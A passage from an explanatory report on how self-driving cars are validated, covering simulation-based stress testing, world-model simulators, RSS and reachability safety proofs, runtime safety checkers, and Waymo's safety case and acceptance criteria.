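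In a 2023 follow-up in *Nature*, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a background vehicle should do something dangerous. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is harmless, which left the network little to learn from. Their "dense" version discards the harmless moments, which made up 99.3 percent of the time steps in one experiment. The reward penalizes crashes that have large weights, since those make the estimate unstable.

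The training also produced a misleading test when the network learned from traffic that it controlled. The test underestimated the car's crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate policy that did not change.

They report that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic. The table gives the number of test drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

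| What they tested | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 meters of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated car, 25 kilometers of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated car, busy German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity's urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

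The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, the free software that later failed 8 of Mcity's 14 licensing scenarios. The car drove on physical tracks but reacted to virtual vehicles. The 25 million figure is the number of drives that ordinary traffic would have required, not the number the car completed.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected crash rate is the same as in their simulation of ordinary traffic. If the simulated drivers are more predictable than real ones, the faster method will give the same wrong crash rate as the ordinary simulation. The tests varied only the road layout and the moving vehicles, not the weather or temporary changes to the road, so they would not have revealed a fault like the one behind California's freeway ban.

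### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing gives up on the crash rate and looks for the most likely way for the car to fail. Researchers first used it on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E.

Here each s is a state of the simulated world, each a is a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up, and E is the set of failures. The goal is to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

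*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a search algorithm to look for collisions in simulations of a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. The algorithm controlled how pedestrians accelerated and how much error the car's measurements of them contained. It received a small penalty for each disturbance, larger for less likely ones, and a very large penalty if the run ended without a collision. The large penalty grew with the distance between the pedestrian and the car, which steered the search toward near misses and then collisions. The car's simple software ignored people until they stepped into the road, and the search found collisions caused by this.

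Many of the failures found this way are useless to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that the search tends to find crashes no car could avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped vehicle, and to find them repeatedly. They added a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones and counted only collisions in which the car had broken mathematical driving rules. With the rules in place, the search found cases such as a car that failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor errors.

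Neither version can show how often the car would crash, because the most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure. Suppose car A can crash in only one way, with a probability of one in a million per trip, while car B can crash in a million different ways, each with a probability of one in a billion per trip. The search would find that car A's most likely crash is 1,000 times as probable as car B's, even though car B crashes 1,000 times as often overall.

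Even the claim that a failure is likely depends on the simulation's assumptions. Koren and colleagues assume that pedestrians on average hold their course, with random variations, but note that real people may respond to the vehicle or not be paying attention. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed some.

### Putting Waymo's software into fatal crashes

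Engineers can also base simulations on real crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which lies largely within the area where Waymo first offered driverless rides. They kept 72 after excluding crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and some others. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results or why.

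The team then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action led to the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

To test the software fairly in the original driver's place, the team adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles' paths would still cross unless the software acted to prevent it. Otherwise, if the original driver had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would have arrived late and missed the crash by luck. They also assumed that the other driver took no evasive action, which made the test harder. They ran each simulation five times and used the worst result.

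The software avoided a collision in all 52 simulations as initiator and in 32 of the 39 (82 percent) as responder. In 20 of those 32, it didn't need to brake hard or swerve. It made another four crashes less severe, all of them with vehicles turning left across its path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles an hour, and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 miles an hour. The remaining three crashes were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

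The software's perfect score as initiator is good evidence that it does not repeat common human errors. The score is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the original drivers had done things like running red lights and drifting out of their lanes, and Waymo designs its software to do neither.

The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Human drivers failed to prevent a death in every case, so the sample leaves out all the situations that people handle safely and the software might not. Even if the software had avoided a collision in all 91 simulations, it could still cause more deaths than it prevents. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not cover crashes that the software might start, or new ones that might happen because people misread what a driverless car is about to do.

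The simulation was also easier than driving on a real street in some ways. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and most reconstructions left out surrounding traffic that might have blocked the car's view. Scanlon and colleagues note that the software only narrowly avoided some intersection crashes, so slightly different conditions could have changed the outcome.

### Checking a simulator against the road

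*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. A test can mix real and simulated parts, as when the Lincoln drove on a real track among virtual cars, so engineers can check parts of a simulator separately.

Some parts of a simulation are easy to check. Waymo brakes its cars hard on a closed course to make sure that the simulated car stops in the same way. It is harder to check whether simulated traffic is realistic. Feng and colleagues compared the speeds and gaps between vehicles in their simulated traffic with recordings, but a close match in everyday driving does not show that simulated people behave realistically in the last second before a crash, which recordings rarely capture.

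A stricter check compares the results of whole tests. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how robotics researchers run the same control programs in simulation and on real robots. They measure how closely the success rates correlate and whether the simulator ranks the programs in the right order. For one learned simulator of tabletop tasks, the correlation was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. A high correlation doesn't rule out a large error. If a simulator made every car look ten times as safe as it is, the simulated and real crash rates would still correlate perfectly.

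Researchers can correct this kind of error by running some trials both in simulation and in reality. The difference between the paired results estimates the simulator's bias, and researchers use that estimate to adjust the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. According to *Physical AI*, this gives a valid confidence interval for real performance, but it reduces the number of real trials needed by only 20 to 25 percent.

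Nobody can collect hundreds of real crashes to pair with simulated ones, as researchers can with a robot dropping a cup. Developers can instead check whether a simulator predicts common events, such as hard braking, but they then have to assume that a simulator that passes this check also predicts crashes correctly. Others make a similar assumption when they use injuries to predict deaths.

Simulation is more reliable for comparing driving software's performance across scenes than for measuring it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that uses the CARLA driving simulator, pairs each unfamiliar scene with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic. If the software fails only in the unfamiliar scene, the change in the scene probably caused the failure. *Fail2Drive* doesn't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

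Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone for deciding whether to deploy. Simulation can reach a scale that real driving can't, but real driving is needed to make the evidence credible.

### Simulators that learn to generate the world

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used world models, which are neural networks that learn from video and other recordings to generate what a car would see next. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes how such a model generates images, the driving software plans a movement in response, and the model then generates the images that would follow from that movement. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation because the car's decisions change what it sees next.

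*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that generates both camera images and lidar data. It is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other vehicles, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. An older technique reconstructs a 3D scene from a recording, but it breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the recording doesn't show what is there. The world model generates the missing parts of the scene.

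Because Genie 3 learned from an enormous variety of videos, Waymo can simulate things its fleet has never encountered. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. The scenes look convincing, but Waymo gives no figures for how well the car's behavior in them predicts its behavior in real ones.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a generated video can look perfect and still be physically impossible. A model that scores well on single predictions may also drift far from reality in a closed loop, where each error feeds into the next prediction. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model in which Xiaomi runs its own driving software in a closed loop. On a public benchmark, Xiaomi compared the model with others using scores for image and video quality, which do not measure whether a car would crash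 in the same places in simulation as on the road.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more relevant check, comparing the plans that driving software made from real images with those it made from generated versions of the same images. The planned positions after four seconds differed by a median of 15 centimeters, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99 percent of images. This is good evidence that the generated images did not distort the software's planning in those scenes. However, the other road users still followed their recorded paths, so the simulation could not show how they would have reacted.

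This check also requires a real image to compare with the generated one, and no such image exists for a tornado the fleet never encountered. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds that generative world models often get much worse in conditions unlike those in their training data. They may therefore be least accurate in the rare scenes engineers most want to simulate. A failure in such a scene is still worth investigating, since engineers can find out whether the car or the simulator caused it. A pass is harder to interpret, because the generated elephant may have been easier to detect than a real one.

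### Scenes that nobody has imagined or recorded

World models make it much easier to test a situation once somebody has thought of it, but engineers won't ask for a danger that hasn't occurred to them. A model could generate scenes at random, but most would be harmless, and others would be so strange that a failure would mean little. Nobody knows the probability p(x) that most of these scenes would occur in real driving, so testers can't weight the failures by likelihood to get a crash rate.

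Some situations arise only because driverless cars are on the road. Pedestrians may learn that robotaxis always yield, or drivers may follow robotaxis too closely because they expect the cars to move off sooner. Records from before the cars arrived contain no examples of this behavior, so a model trained only on those records has little basis for predicting it.

Engineers can use records of road driving to estimate roughly how likely the next surprising event is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of events that are so far the only ones of their kind by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprising events, and 40 of them are unlike any of the others, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4 percent. This estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events into kinds, and on the fleet continuing to drive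 in similar places. It does not measure how dangerous the new event will be.

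## Mathematical proofs that a car will not cause a crash

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations, including ones nobody has imagined, as long as they satisfy its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the situations that somebody ran. Proofs about driving show that if the assumptions hold and the car follows a certain rule, a certain kind of crash cannot happen. Engineers still need evidence that the assumptions hold on the road, so a proof can only be one part of a wider argument for safety.

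The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a goal of cars 1,000 times safer than human drivers and estimates that demonstrating this on the road would take 30 billion miles. A proof about a driving rule requires no test driving, and it still applies after a software update as long as the car obeys the rule.

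### How far behind is far enough

The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap has to make up the difference between the distances the two cars need to stop:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

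or zero if that is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

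Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles an hour), ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 meters before braking and 55.1 meters while braking, and the front car stops in 25 meters. The safe gap is therefore about 40 meters, or two seconds of driving.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking. The last column of the table shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry at this speed if every car were five meters long and kept exactly the safe gap.

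| Assumption | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 8 | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Rear car brakes better | 6 | 8 | 22 m | 2,670 |
| Both cars brake equally well | 8 | 8 | 13 m | 4,040 |
| Front car brakes harder | 4 | 10 | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 4 | No limit | 65 m | 1,020 |
| Rear car on ice, front car on dry road | 1 | 8 | 206 m | 340 |

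A company could nearly halve the required gap to the car ahead by assuming that its cars always brake at 6 m/s² or more. The proof would remain valid, but it would no longer apply when wet or overheated brakes slowed the car at only 4 m/s². For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values used in the proof.

A broken assumption does not always lead to a crash, because the formula assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has left only 40 meters, then in the worst case the rear car needs five more meters to stop and hits the front car at about 14 miles an hour. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it stops in time.

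The formula can also give an unsafe gap when the conditions of its proof don't hold. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) considered a rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a front car that brakes at 4. The formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car would gain almost two meters on the front car before their speeds matched, so if it started one meter behind, it would crash, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the other car's. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for when it brakes harder.

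Software can check this kind of reasoning line by line. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proves that the rule prevents collisions in the paper's model.

### From one safe moment to the next

The formula applies to a single emergency. To cover a whole trip, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use proof by induction, showing that each safe moment leads to another.

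They call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. Once that happens, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for the response time ρ. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous.

If the gap is safe now, it would have to shrink to d before the rear car could hit the front one. At that moment the rear car has just enough room to respond and stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car therefore cannot hit the front car before the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. If it stops, it may set off again only when the gap is safe. Either way, the next stretch of driving also begins with a safe gap, so the same argument applies to it.

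A car following RSS works out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one, without having to predict the rest of the trip or consider all the surrounding traffic together. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

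Other RSS rules forbid reckless cut-ins, require care where the view is blocked, and let a car use its right of way only when other drivers yield it. For example, a car with a green light must still brake for another car stuck in the intersection if there is enough room.

### Causing a crash and being in one

No rule can keep a car out of every crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't escape if another car swerves into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay parked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It holds a car responsible for a crash if the car failed to respond to a dangerous situation as the rules require.

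The rules also require a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car must swerve around an object that suddenly appears in its path, even across a lane line, if this would not cause another collision.

If all road users followed the RSS rules, and its assumptions, such as those about braking, held, there would be no collisions. In real traffic, a car can follow the rules and still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car following another at 30 meters per second (67 miles an hour). If it brakes at 10 m/s², it needs about 45 meters to stop, and drivers commonly leave much less. RSS allows the shorter gap because it lets the car assume that the one ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped vehicle, the follower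 may hit that vehicle without being responsible. The driver who swerved was not in the collision, so possibly no one is clearly responsible for it.

A car that never causes a crash can still be hit by another driver, and the people inside would be hurt just as badly. A proof that a car will not cause crashes therefore can't replace a crash rate, which includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Responsibility also depends on the chosen definition. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which it applies only as a cross-check. It replays a simulated crash with a reference driver in place of the automated driving system (ADS), and blames the ADS if the reference driver would have avoided the crash.

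### Computing everywhere others could go

RSS applies the same formulas to every road. Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed an alternative called reachability analysis, in which the car repeatedly computes every position that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a trial of the method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

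*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, explains why the car has to produce these proofs while driving. Even a crude description of a scene with ten other road users and five lanes allows about 10⁸² different situations, far too many to verify in advance. During a drive, the car only has to verify the situation it is in.

It starts with where each road user might be now, allowing for measurement errors, and works out everywhere that person or vehicle could get to by accelerating, braking or steering within assumed limits. It does the same for itself along its planned path, allowing for small deviations. The plan is safe if

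O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t up to the planning horizon,

where O(t) is the area that the car or the others could occupy at time t. In words, the two areas never overlap.

These areas grow quickly. If another car is traveling at 20 meters per second and can speed up or brake at 8 m/s², its front bumper could be anywhere along an 8-meter stretch after one second and a 32-meter stretch after two. If the autonomous car looked much further ahead, it might find the whole road blocked. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the intended route, followed by an emergency maneuver to a safe state, such as stopping or moving onto the shoulder.

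The car starts along its route only after verifying and storing such a maneuver. A moment later, it looks for a new one that starts further along. If it finds one, it drives on. Otherwise, it carries out the stored one, which already allowed for everything the others might do. As in RSS, safety at one moment ensures safety at the next. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which applies the idea to road users hidden from view, states that the guarantee assumes the car starts out safe and the computed areas leave nothing out.

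In one simulation, a pedestrian stepped out against a red light 20 meters in front of a car going 31 miles an hour, and the car avoided a collision by using its emergency maneuver. The calculation took 14 milliseconds. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports tests on recorded city traffic in which the car executed only safe maneuvers, even when its route planner did not take other road users into account.

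Reachability analysis can account for the details of a particular scene, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a few parameters that a regulator can easily discuss. Both methods depend on limits that somebody has to choose.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume limits on how others move, and these are hard to set for pedestrians. Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², so someone standing still could move 1.2 meters in two seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 2 m/s² in an example, which would allow 4 meters. But they also assume that a pedestrian standing in a residential street who starts to walk will begin slowing down after half a second, and so move only half a meter in total. A child chasing a ball may well keep running. Reachability analysis can drop the assumption that someone will follow a traffic rule once the car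 detects them breaking it, but by then the car may have too little room to stop.

How well a car will brake is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list conditions that affect braking, including the slope and curve of the road, the tires, and water on the brakes. On ice, a 5 percent downhill slope would more than double the 206-meter gap in the table. These conditions can also change during a stop.

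Perception is the largest gap in the proof, because a car can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. If each does so with probability p in an hour of driving, the chance of a joint miss is at most

3·c·p²,

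where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the result is three in ten billion, which meets their target of one in a billion. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test the systems separately.

However, this amount of data can't establish that c is small. If no two systems failed together in 100,000 hours, the 3/n rule would show only that joint failures are probably rarer than three per 100,000 hours, a limit 30,000 times too high. The argument therefore depends on engineering reasons to expect different errors, for example that bad weather affects cameras more than radar. Such reasons provide some evidence, but the systems may still fail on the same difficult inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about separately developed programs.

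*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that combining RSS, verified software and reliability figures for the sensors could put a provable limit on a car's risk. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because no car can be guaranteed to recognize everything unfamiliar. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. The post's title now includes the phrase. This is a sensible way to settle the dispute, since it acknowledges what the proofs achieve and makes clear that they depend on assumptions.

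### Caution in dense traffic

Engineers can make the assumptions safer by choosing more pessimistic values, but the car then has to keep larger gaps. In dense traffic, another driver may move into a 40-meter gap. A five-meter car in the middle of that gap leaves 17.5 meters on each side. The automated car has done nothing wrong but has to drop back, which opens a gap for the next driver. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative.

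Koopman and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to want a car that always prepares for the worst case. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, each with its own strict limits. The car could then follow other vehicles more closely on dry roads, but the proof would hold only if the car had correctly identified the conditions.

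Reachability analysis may disrupt traffic flow less because it looks only a few seconds ahead and at first assumes that others obey the law. Althoff said in a statement from TUM (2020), the university where the method was developed, that the safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the developers, and simulated drivers may not exploit a cautious car as real ones do.

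### Writing the assumptions down

Because these proofs depend so much on their assumptions, engineers have begun to standardize how developers state them. In April 2022 the IEEE Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety, part of an international association of engineers, published IEEE 2846. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do in a set of driving scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions in any model they use to keep the car safe.

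A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to identify which scenarios apply, update the assumptions as a situation develops, and validate the chosen values. The group has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025.

The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Its main benefit is that a regulator can ask a company what it assumes about, for example, the braking of the car in front, and compare the answer with measurements from real traffic.

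### A checker around a learned driver

Many newer systems use end-to-end learning, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that formal verification of such networks is far less advanced than benchmark testing, which still provides most of the public evidence of their safety.

RSS is suited to proof because its rules refer to distances and speeds. An end-to-end network may never calculate these explicitly, and nobody can define mathematically which camera images contain a pedestrian, so it is unclear what a proof would have to establish. Even simpler claims are difficult to prove. In experiments with simulated robots, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) computed limits on where a small neural network could send a robot. These limits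 grew indefinitely, even though the robot's actual paths stayed within a bounded area.

Engineers can put a separate checker around the network instead of proving the network itself safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. In a car, the network proposes a path, and the checker uses RSS or reachability analysis to work out whether the car could still avoid a collision. If not, the checker substitutes a fallback such as braking.

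The proof then covers only the checker and the fallback, and it holds whatever the network outputs. A company could retrain the network every week without redoing the proof.

Recent designs intervene in different ways. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a large language model. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that measures how much room would be left if the car started braking now, and mixes braking into the network's command when that room gets too small. The filter's guarantee holds only within the assumptions of the operational design domain. In commercial systems, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a separate safety-certified system for perception and planning, and reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design.

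It is important for the checker to have its own perception, because a checker that relied on the network's list of objects would miss any pedestrian the network missed. But the checker and the network will then sometimes disagree, and a checker that brakes for objects that aren't there can cause a rear-end crash. The checker must also intervene early enough to allow for delays. At 20 meters per second, with the values used earlier, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about three meters to the safe gap.

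Verifying the checker also matters. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* also tested a safety filter that was itself a neural network, and only 46.4 percent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* doubted that any checker could work, because it would either restrict the car so much that it drives badly or allow actions that nobody can prove safe. The objection is weakest for following distance, where the checker needs little more than positions, speeds and a formula. It is much stronger for rules that depend on understanding a scene. Keeping a safe distance from other vehicles would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed construction area on Highway 101. A checker could forbid cars to enter closed lanes, but it would first have to recognize that a lane was closed, and Waymo's cars may have failed to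 do that.

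## The safety case: one argument from many kinds of evidence

Road miles, driving tests, simulations and proofs each cover part of what a driverless car has to do, and none is enough on its own to justify a launch. Companies usually combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

The safety case is older than driverless cars. Kelly (2003) describes how European regulators moved from requiring developers to follow detailed safety codes to requiring them to argue that their systems were safe enough. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), international rules for approving automated vehicles now require such an argument too.

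### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence, such as a test result or a crash record, supports the claim. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. Assumptions are the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. Rebuttals are reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence, and a good safety case answers them or lists them as unanswered.

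Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Next to each argument, the tables have columns for the evidence, its limitations and the alternatives that Waymo rejected.

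### A closed freeway lane, from claim to test results

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car handles a blocked lane acceptably. That is too vague to test, so the company instead claims that this software release poses no unreasonable risk on freeways in the operational design domain where road crews have closed a lane with cones or signs. The company might then divide this claim into three smaller ones.

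| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the car detects the closure in time to stay out | In recordings of 3,000 separate closures, none used in training, the software detects every one from at least 170 meters away | The software misses ramps closed only by a sign |
| Priority: the car stays out even when there is another hazard in the open lane | In thousands of simulations with debris or a slow truck ahead, the car brakes and stays in the open lane | The car drives between the cones to avoid the truck |
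| Recovery: if the car enters anyway, it slows down and stops or leaves safely | In track tests with dummy workers, the car slows immediately and hits none of them | The car continues at freeway speed |

The figure of 170 meters is about the distance a car needs to stop from 65 miles an hour if it takes one second to respond and then brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s².

Even if the software detected all 3,000 closures, it could still miss one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a fleet that passes 500 closures a night would miss one every two nights, so the company also needs good evidence for priority and recovery. The closures must also differ from each other, because 3,000 recordings of the same 40 closures would show little about any others.

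This branch of the argument relies on crews setting out cones and signs in the usual way. An obvious rebuttal is that after a crash, police may close a lane with only flares and a parked patrol car. The company could answer by testing its cars in such closures, or by keeping them off a freeway whenever police report a crash there. If it does neither, it should record the remaining risk and its reasons for accepting it.

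Waymo's cars have produced evidence against all three claims, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or done both. The defect could also cause cars to drive through construction zones at speed.

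Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,871 vehicles and finished updating the software on June 29. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones a more appropriate priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. These changes closely match the three claims, but they were apparently not enough to prevent California's freeway ban in November.

### Turning "unreasonable risk" into something testable

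A safety case also has to define "acceptably safe". The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under an industry standard that Favarò and colleagues quote, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition contains no number, so a company has to translate it into acceptance criteria, which state what must be true of the system, and targets, the values that show it is true.

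The 2023 paper sorts hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioral hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from the rest of the service, such as badly secured cargo or a malicious person getting into the vehicle. The categories overlap, since an electronic fault can make a car drive dangerously.

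For behavioral hazards, Waymo records which parts of the problem each method covers:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to it
- whether the method tests obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car was working normally or had a fault
- whether the results describe single events or overall rates

The comparison with the NIEON reference driver, for example, covers how a normally working car avoids collisions when someone else makes a mistake. Waymo therefore needs other evidence about conflicts that its own cars start, such as by driving into a closed lane. The comparison's results are also weaker for the most severe crashes.

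For each method, the safety case argues that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Both claims are necessary, because a car can easily pass a test with a low pass mark. Favarò and colleagues published this approach without the safety case itself, so outsiders can examine the form of the argument but can't judge whether it succeeds.

### Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria

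*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to approve a new version of its system, but leaves out the targets. The last column of the table shows the main values a reader would need to apply each criterion.

| Criterion | What it measures | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Probability and worst plausible severity of harm from faults, design limitations and foreseeable misuse; progress in analyzing and reducing these risks | Risk targets |
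| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Level of risk that requires action |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement, and the risk from any it fails | Limit for "very low" risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver | Minimum score for each group of scenarios |
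| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark | Required margin and confidence |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, including delays to other traffic | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in tests and on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria | Targets for each context |
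| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, the car's performance in them, and how often new ones turn up | Minimum coverage and the frequency at which a scenario gets priority |
| Conservative severity estimates | Worst plausible harm from each software bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it | Severity cutoffs |
| Risk management | Risk from missing or inadequate requirements, and how quickly staff resolve the issues | Collision rates behind each risk level, and deadlines |
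| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, and how well the monitoring program works | Thresholds for suspending service |

The high-severity criterion gives its frequency as a placeholder, "X%". Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before they can set minimum values. They refer readers to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some targets. Agreeing on measures first is a reasonable way to write a standard, but until minimum values are set, two companies could apply the same twelve criteria and accept very different levels of risk.

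Waymo has no formula for combining the criteria into a single score. Favarò and colleagues think that risks from such different sources cannot currently be added up, so the company relies on an overall judgment. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

Three groups within the company share responsibility for approval. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before each review and decides whether to deploy the new version.

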